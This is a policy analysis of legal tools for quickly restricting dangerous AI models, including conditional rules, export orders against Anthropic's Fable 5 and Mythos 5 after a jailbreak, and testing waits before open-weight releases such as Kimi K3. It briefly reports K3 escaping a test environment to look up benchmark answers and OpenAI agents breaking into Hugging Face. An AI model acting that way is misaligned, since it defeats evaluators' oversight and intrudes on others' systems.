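
The Clean Air Act requires states to write contingency measures into their plans for areas that violate a national air quality standard. These measures take effect if an area misses its deadline for meeting the standard, without further action by the state or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In California's San Joaquin Valley, for example, the local air district adopted a wood-burning rule in 2019 that included stricter limits, to apply 60 days after EPA finalises a finding that the valley has missed a standard for fine particles. Sixty days is quick for a pollution rule, but EPA has six months after the deadline to decide whether an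 area has met the standard, and it has often taken longer.

Rules written in advance can work much faster on stock exchanges. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The exchanges adopted these thresholds in 2012 with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 9 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the index fell 7% within about four minutes of the opening. Trading stopped at once, without anyone having to weigh evidence, because the trigger was a public number that computers could read.

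A badly designed trigger can cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China introduced stock market trading halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both levels that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought investors were rushing to sell before a halt could trap them. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. A developer that expects a restriction on its model has a similar reason to publish the weights early.

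The certifying official may also do nothing. Congress planned for agency inaction in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which gave EPA deadlines for setting treatment standards. If EPA missed a deadline, the law would automatically ban land disposal of the wastes involved. Lawyers call this provision a "hammer", and it gave both the agency and the industry a reason to finish the standards on time.

### A specimen rule for open weights

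Mark and Scher argue that no US agency can currently restrict the publication of open weights, so a rule of this kind would probably need a new statute. The sample rule below assumes that Congress has passed one and uses the earlier example of a danger level, a 20-hour time horizon in hacking.

1. This rule takes effect when the Director of CAISI certifies that any AI model, open or closed, has reached a 20-hour time horizon on the published hacking test. The Director must have a second laboratory repeat the test, and must decide within 14 days of receiving the first result. If the Director makes no decision, the rule takes effect on the fifteenth day.
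2. While the rule is in effect, nobody may publish the weights of a listed model or offer a listed model whose weights someone else has published.
3. The Director lists every open-weight or planned open-weight model that reaches the same level on the same test. A listing also covers the model's derivatives, except those that the Director has tested and found to be below the level.
4. A developer may challenge a listing in a federal court. The government must prove the test result, and the court must rule within 14 days. The listing stays in force in the meantime.
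5. The rule lapses 180 days after it takes effect. The Director may renew it once, for another 180 days, after a new test.

The court's deadline is short partly for constitutional reasons. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could hold back a film only briefly, and only if a judge ruled promptly and the censor bore the burden of proof. If courts decide that model weights are speech, they would probably strike down a rule without similar protections.

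The table applies the specimen to a hypothetical release. Day 0 is the day a closed model first reaches the danger level, and the open-weight model follows five months later.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An American company's new closed model reaches a 21-hour time horizon, and the company reports this to CAISI |
| 9 | The UK's AISI repeats the test and confirms the result |
| 12 | The Director certifies the result and the rule takes effect, but no open-weight model is close to the level |
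| 150 | Another American developer launches a model on its own servers and says it will publish the weights on day 161 |
| 151 | CAISI starts testing the new model through its API |
| 156 | The model reaches 22 hours and the Director lists it |
| 158 | The developer goes to court |
| 161 | The planned publication date passes and the weights stay private |
| 172 | The court's deadline to rule on the listing |
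| 192 | The rule lapses unless the Director has renewed it |

The government needs 12 days to switch the conditional rule on and another six to apply it to the new model. An ordinary major rule proposed on day 0 would take effect around day 426, almost nine months after the weights had spread. The conditional rule takes just as long to write and debate, but the government does that work before day 0. Under the trigger formula, a response this fast also lets the government set the trigger at the danger level itself.

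The five-day margin before publication is small. If CAISI needed two weeks to test the model, it would finish four days after the release. Testing would then be the stage to speed up, which CAISI could do by having staff, computers and test environments ready in advance.

A developer could also avoid the specimen rule by publishing the weights on launch day, as DeepSeek did with the V4 preview. The Director can't list a model that nobody outside the company has tested, and the rule gives a developer with a borderline model a reason to skip a period of hosted access like the eleven days Moonshot allowed for K3. Requiring a test before publication would close this gap.

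The specimen rule would also be weak against a developer in Beijing such as Moonshot, which could ignore the listing. The rule would still bind American repositories and hosts, and that would limit the use of a model as large as K3 but not of one small enough to run on a laptop.

The rule may also be out of date when it is needed. Legislators who chose a hacking test in 2024 would have picked one that current models mastered long ago. The statute could instead define the danger level in words, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help, and require CAISI to publish a suitable test every year. That would give the agency more discretion, but a rule tied to a score on an obsolete test would be useless.

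### Covering a whole class at once

Clause 3 lists derivatives together with their parent because nobody could list them one at a time. Drug regulators have faced the same problem. When a government bans a synthetic drug, a chemist can alter the molecule slightly and sell a new drug that the ban does not cover.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally has to obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department and consider eight factors before it can control a drug. In 1984 Congress added a shortcut for drugs that pose an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA can temporarily put such a drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, after considering only three of the factors, as long as it publishes a notice at least 30 days beforehand. The temporary order originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Since 2012 it has lasted two years and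 can be extended by one more year.

Even with this shortcut, the DEA fell behind the chemists. It issued temporary orders for acetyl fentanyl in July 2015, butyryl fentanyl in May 2016 and furanyl fentanyl in November 2016, and more variants kept appearing. In December 2017 it announced that it would control the whole class. The order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. It covered every substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of chemical change, including substances nobody had made yet.

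The class order was due to expire after two years, but Congress extended it repeatedly until the HALT Fentanyl Act made the control permanent on 16 July 2025. The temporary order had taken 39 days to adopt, and the permanent control followed almost seven and a half years later. Without the temporary order, the variants would have been legal to sell for much of that time unless prosecutors could show, case by case, that each was "substantially similar" to a controlled drug.

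GAO reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with these variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China also controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019, so the US order does not account for all of the decline. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. Chemists also turned to nitazenes, a different family of opioids outside the definition. A class rule can stop people from making small changes to get around a ban, but it does not remove what is already in circulation or prevent a switch to something else.

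The class also included some substances that turned out to have little or no opioid effect. Researchers objected that Schedule I made them hard to study, and in 2021 the Biden administration proposed a simpler way to release harmless ones from control. The specimen's exception for derivatives that test below the danger level has the same purpose, since a heavily compressed version of a listed model may have lost the ability that caused the listing.

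A laboratory can determine from a sample whether a molecule belongs to the fentanyl class. AI models are harder to classify because two models with the same structure and size can differ greatly in what they can do. The specimen therefore defines its class by test results and by descent from a parent model. Descent is easy to check when the uploader names the parent, but harder when a company hides it, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2.

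### Interim final rules and the 0Y521 category

A government without a suitable conditional rule can still act quickly if it already has emergency powers. Most of the relevant US powers belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule this way.

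The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the November rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Reports of its starting date differed because the rule took effect on publication but gives data centres that already supplied significant computing power to these companies 90 days to obtain a licence. The public has 60 days to comment. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the department announced that it would.

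Comments that arrive after a rule has taken effect may have little influence. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended this rule about six weeks later, and in November 2026 its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 2027. BIS did not consider public comments on the original rule in that decision and left them for later rulemakings.

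The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has a holding category, called 0Y521, for new technologies that do not fit its existing lists. The Y stands for a letter that identifies the product type, such as D for software. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the category nine months after BIS proposed it. The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada. A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. Further extensions require the under secretary to find that they are in the national interest. Companies can send BIS comments,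 but they can't use its ordinary appeals process.

The best precedent for AI is a listing from January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images to its 0Y521 series, and the control applied from the day of publication. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) gives the deadline for comments as 6 March, two months later. The United States proposed a shared control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the listing twice, to January 2023. In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No.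 5 to Part 774* still listed only this software and an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, and both end dates had passed years before.

A listing in 0Y521 can describe a class of products instead of one company's product. BIS could therefore use it to control any American developer's unpublished weights above a certain capability from the day it published the description. BIS would also have to address the exclusion for published material, since a developer could otherwise escape the control by publishing the weights.

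### Is-informed letters

BIS can act even faster against a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which requires the company to have a licence for certain exports from the moment the letter arrives. BIS does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to certain customers in China, and that a broader public rule often follows. In August 2022, for example, a letter barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and a general rule followed about six weeks later.

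The table compares these instruments with the specimen.

| Instrument | Who decides | Takes effect | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary drug order | DEA, after notifying the health department | At least 30 days after a public notice | 2 years, plus 1 | No direct appeal, but defendants can challenge it at trial |
| Interim final rule on exports | Commerce Department | On publication, or later if the rule allows time to comply | Until the department changes it | Public comments afterwards |
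| 0Y521 listing | Commerce, with Defense and State | On publication | 1 year, extendable | No ordinary appeal |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | On receipt | Until the department changes it | Negotiation, a licence application or a lawsuit |
| Specimen rule | Director of CAISI | On listing, once the rule is active | 180 days, renewable once | Court ruling within 14 days |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

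Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

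Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the White House. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

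Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am the next day, so Anthropic took at most about seven hours to comply. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown a day after the order, perhaps because it was already 13 June in London.

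Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The letter, which NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from Bloomberg's copy, instead requires a licence before Anthropic exports the models to any destination or releases them to any "foreign person". Anthropic had no licence, so the immediate effect was much the same. But the export rules do not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so the letter covered fewer people inside the country than an order covering all foreign nationals would have. The letter also did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans at home. Anthropic did that because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

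The two accounts also describe the reason for the order differently, but both are accurate. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, while Reuters reported that it cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. The letter named the type of risk, as the regulation requires, but did not describe the jailbreak or present any evidence.

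Anthropic's first statement about the jailbreak mentioned a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It had since tested the same tasks on other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce that code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept the public from using a capability that was already available from a Chinese company.

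Talks went on almost daily. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5, which had stayed offline until then, returned to the public on 1 July.

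In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it stops more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

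### The disputed legal basis

The letter cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two main problems with the letter. First, the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, which was unprecedented. Second, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend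 export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department could reply that access may amount to handing over the technology, because users could distil a model through its answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out its source code. The article concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain.

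The 2018 Act, as reproduced on the legal reference site LegalFix, allows interim controls, including letters informing a company that it needs a licence, on emerging technologies that the government has identified. The identification process must include a notice and comment period. If the department never completed that process for AI models, the interim control may have had no legal basis. The other power cited in the letter does not depend on this process.

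The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled these questions, so the department can use the same legal theory again.

### The same order against published weights

The letter worked within hours because Anthropic alone controlled access to both models, could switch them off on its own servers, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic could also switch them back on, so the government could correct a mistake within a day of recognising it.

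The letter came three days after the launch. By the same point after K3's release, companies in several countries were hosting the model, and compressed versions had been online for at least a day. The same letter to Moonshot would have changed nothing for people who already had copies, even if Moonshot had been an American company willing to obey.

An emergency order could still stop an American developer from releasing an open-weight model it has announced but not yet uploaded. The legal case would be stronger in one respect, because publication sends the files themselves abroad, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. The order would be as easy to reverse as the one against Anthropic, since the developer could publish later. But officials would have to decide before the upload, and the Amazon researchers found their jailbreak only after Fable 5 was on sale.

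### The costs of acting quickly

Emergency orders leave officials little time to check the evidence. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The public has not seen that evaluation. If Anthropic's tests are right, even a day of testing the Amazon technique on other models would have shown that it gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have had other evidence, but there was no sign of it in the letter.

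Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and said that none had to. Licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Waiting for their review might have taken days or weeks, which would have defeated the purpose of an emergency order, but they could have reviewed it after the letter went out.

It is harder to judge whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly. The Pentagon was already fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available. An executive order of 2 June had also ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models, ten days before the letter imposed one. But OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's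 request later that month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the department would have sent the same letter to a company it liked.

The threat of another letter also makes voluntary requests harder to refuse. The June executive order asks developers to let the government examine models before release, but does not require it. Asked what would happen if a company declined, Kessler said BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer who hears that may cooperate with any request, even one with no legal basis.

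The order also hurt people whom the government had no reason to restrict. Chatham House recounts that the EU was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and lost it within days. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to fix the flaw.

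The damage was limited because the order lasted only 18 days and customers could use other models in the meantime. A longer order against an open-weight model would affect different users, including hospitals and small companies that chose the model because they could run it on their own machines. They would keep any version they already had but would have to wait for improvements.

### Safeguards

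Both Anthropic and its critics in government accept that officials sometimes need to block a release. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A few days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Their bill came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

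The most detailed list of missing safeguards is in Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which two Democrats and two Republicans sent on 18 June. They asked what tests the government had run, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had judged all of them by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide whether to lift the order, on what criteria and by when. A statute could require the department to answer these questions whenever it issues an emergency order.

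Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Governments could use it to decide when a flaw in a hosted model justifies an order. The scale is less useful for open-weight models because anyone with the files can remove the safeguards, so officials should judge those models by what they can do without safeguards.

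Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish its technical criteria in the 0Y521 category. This would clearly improve on private letters, since it requires two other departments to agree, applies to every developer and has an end date. It still offers no ordinary appeal, so Congress would have to add one.

Deadlines that start after the order would not delay it. A statute could require the department to publish its evidence within seven days, give a court another seven to rule, and end the order after 30 days unless the other departments agreed to extend it. Lutnick could still have sent the letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, but the department would have had to publish its evidence by 19 June, a judge would have had to rule by 26 June, and the order would have expired on 12 July unless extended.

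## Making publication wait for a test

A waiting period gives testers a fixed amount of time to examine a model before the developer may publish its weights. It delays the release, whereas conditional rules and emergency orders speed up the government's response. With a waiting period, officials don't have to depend on how much notice a company chooses to give.

US antitrust law already makes large mergers wait for review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If the antitrust agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead. In a few per cent of cases the agencies ask for more information, and the companies usually have to wait another 30 days after supplying it. Congress required the wait because courts found it hard to separate companies that had already merged.

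The United States has no rule that makes developers wait for a test before publishing model weights. However, Moonshot AI chose to launch Kimi K3 on its servers first and promised to release the weights eleven days later.

### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 and promises the weights by 27 July |
| 4–8 | 20–24 July | US officials accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 and mention sanctions |
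| 7 | 23 July | The British and American testing institutes publish a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability |
| 8 | 24 July | Technology companies publish a letter against premature restrictions |
| 9–10 | 25–26 July | More companies sign, including Google |
| 11 | 27 July | Anthropic's chief executive calls for mandatory testing, and Moonshot publishes the weights |

UK AISI and CAISI ran two main tests. One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The score gives credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, but the top US models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

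The other test was AISI's simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. According to TechInformed, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore probably less than half of the work. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

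Ten attempts are few, but they can settle some questions. Suppose the danger level is an even chance of completing this attack. A model with that ability would succeed once or not at all in ten attempts with probability

(1 + 10) / 2<sup>10</sup> = 1.1%,

so K3 was almost certainly below the level, at least on this network.

The comparison with US models needs some care because the institutes switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal might have found it more useful than a model that was better at hacking but refused to help.

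Seven days were not enough for a full examination. The institutes called their results preliminary and said that K3's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They published nothing on whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon or how it behaved when it worked unsupervised. In August, when anyone could already download the weights, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

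Moonshot published K3's technical report together with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Unless the company shared the report privately, the testers worked without it. Unless they had the weights, they also could not do things that attackers could do a few days later, such as training the model further on examples of attacks. A mandatory waiting period should therefore start when the developer gives testers the weights and documentation, rather than when it announces the model.

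### How long government assessments have taken

CAISI's report on K3 was its fifth on Chinese open-weight models and the first to come out before the model's weights. Times in the table start from the date the weights were published.

| Model | Weights | Report | Delay | What CAISI reported on | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 days | Performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Help with biological weapons |
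| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 days | The same report | The same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 days | Performance, censorship | All safeguards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | Performance, cost | All safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 22 days | Performance, hijacking, refusals in hacking and biology | Versions with refusals removed |
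| Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 4 days early | Hacking | Everything else |

The assessments have become faster, but the quick ones were narrow. Both reports that examined safeguards in detail took at least three weeks, even for the newest model each covered. The GLM-5.2 report probably took longer than its date suggests, since CAISI dated it 8 July but included Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

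The broader tests revealed security weaknesses that a capability score cannot show. In the September 2025 report, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. It was also 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it was working on. CAISI's report on K2 Thinking, published five weeks after the model's release, has no comparable figures, although CAISI did measure how closely the model's answers in four languages followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

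None of the five reports covers a model whose refusals somebody has removed, the version that worries regulators most. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and could have made such a version, but it tested only the original. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. If so, testing took less than 3% of the 253 days between R1's release and the report on it. A waiting period therefore needs a deadline for the decision as well as for the tests.

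### How long the wait should be

The length follows from the time that testing, decision and appeal take. Suppose that a first round of tests takes ten days, slightly longer than the K3 assessment so that a second team can cover biology at the same time, and that officials then have four days to decide. If the model is clearly harmless, the developer can publish after 14 days. If it comes close to the danger level, the agency runs a full assessment of 30 days and has seven more to decide. A developer who is refused permission can go to court, which must rule within 14 days. The longest possible wait is

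14 + 30 + 7 + 14 = 65 days.

Few developers would wait that long. If one model in ten needs the full assessment, the average wait before the agency's decision is

14 + 0.1 × (30 + 7) = 17.7 days,

about half of the 37 days that a full assessment of every model would take.

This wait would be fairly cheap. In the earlier example of a model worth $12 billion, a three-month delay cost $1 billion, so an 18-day delay would cost about $200 million. If publication might cause $100 billion of harm and the wait allowed the government to prevent half of it, the wait would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm exceeded 0.4%. For the $4 billion restriction in the same example, the chance had to exceed 8%. The developer can reduce the cost further by submitting the model before its launch, or by selling hosted access during the wait, as Moonshot did.

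The agency needs enough staff to keep to the schedule. At two notable open-weight models a month, one team would spend 20 days a month on first tests and an average of six on full assessments. Models would have to wait whenever several developers published close together. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

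The law also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under the merger rules, the deal can go ahead if the agency doesn't act in time. The same default for weights would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous one through. The agency could reduce that risk by asking a court for more time.

### Why no binding measure followed the K3 assessment

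The US government had four days between the assessment and the release of K3's weights. That would have been too short for any ordinary rule, but the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had taken effect in hours, so lack of time alone does not explain why the government issued no binding measure against K3 before publication.

The US government also lacked jurisdiction over Moonshot. It could have told Hugging Face and American cloud companies not to host K3, but it could not have made Moonshot keep the weights private.

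The assessment gave officials little reason to try to hold up publication. K3 was a much weaker hacker than models that American companies were already selling, although it was better than any earlier open-weight model. Officials' main complaint was about distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable while defending open models in general. Moonshot denied the accusation. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch, because the government's order had kept it offline for much of June. Even if the accusation was true, it concerned how Moonshot had built K3 and was not evidence that publishing the weights would be dangerous.

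The White House also lacked the political will to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how to respond to the models. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After an outcry from the technology industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials also expected no hard measures before President Xi's visit in September.

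A waiting period is most useful when the government can bind the developer and the model's danger is uncertain. K3 met only the second condition. If it had been an American model, the government could have stopped the release, but the test results would not have justified doing so. If the tests had shown that K3 was dangerous, officials might have been willing to act against American hosts, but Moonshot could still have published the model. Another month of waiting would have produced better evidence, perhaps on biology, but it would not have given the government power over Moonshot or grounds to stop the release.

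### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used the same interval for its next model. It launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time, and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported their publication on 5 November.

This time the developer, Moonshot, acted on the risk itself by removing hacking-related material from the training data and from the exercises it used in later training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published version scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

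The cuts were real but small compared with the progress since July. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test three months earlier, so its successor was still far more capable, as Constantin notes. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, which supports the claim that K3.1 Pro did not set a new record for open-weight models. Leaving material out of training is probably harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the model has no hidden skill to unlock. But someone with enough computing power can still train the model on hacking examples, and its 81% score is a high starting point.

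K3.1 Pro deserved at least as much outside testing as K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that, before its weights were public, the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Yet neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published an assessment during the second wait. A voluntary wait gives testers time to assess a model but does not require them to do so. Under a mandatory scheme, the agency would have had to report on K3.1 Pro or explain why it had not.

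### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July, the day after the K3 assessment. Its first signatories included 32 companies and organisations, Nvidia among them, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The industry had organised its opposition in nine days, before the government had chosen a measure.

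The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued against a ban. They said that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models, that many outside teams can find and fix a model's weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They also thought open models would lower prices and let companies keep control of their data.

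Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and said that testing should settle the question.

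Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and would gain from weaker Chinese competition. David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's denial that he supports a ban, since he openly supports action against distillation and chip smuggling. However, such action could have some of the effects of a ban.

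The two sides disagree less about testing than the dispute suggests. The letter opposes prohibition and premature restrictions, and a two-week wait that ends in permission for most models is much milder than either. They disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. The letter would allow publication until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas Amodei would make the developer wait until someone has checked. Testing cannot fully settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because that also depends on how fast hospitals and software makers can use them. But a decision about a particular model only requires knowing whether it gives attackers something new, which testing can show.

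Others would require testing before a model enters the market instead of before its release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that any model, including a Chinese open-weight one, must pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can offer it in the United States. The government could withdraw a model later if further tests found a flaw. According to the article, China already screens models, including foreign ones, before anyone can offer them to the Chinese public, although that screening concerns political content.

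*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests reaching a similar result in stages. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cannot issue binding rules, but other instruments can make its voluntary standards binding. Defence contracts, for example, now require compliance with its guidance on protecting sensitive government information. After that, the Commerce Department could use its powers over technology supply chains, as it did in January 2025 when it banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected cars. That rule took more than ten months from the first request for comments to the final text, so the department would have to adopt the general rule well before the release of the model it was meant for.

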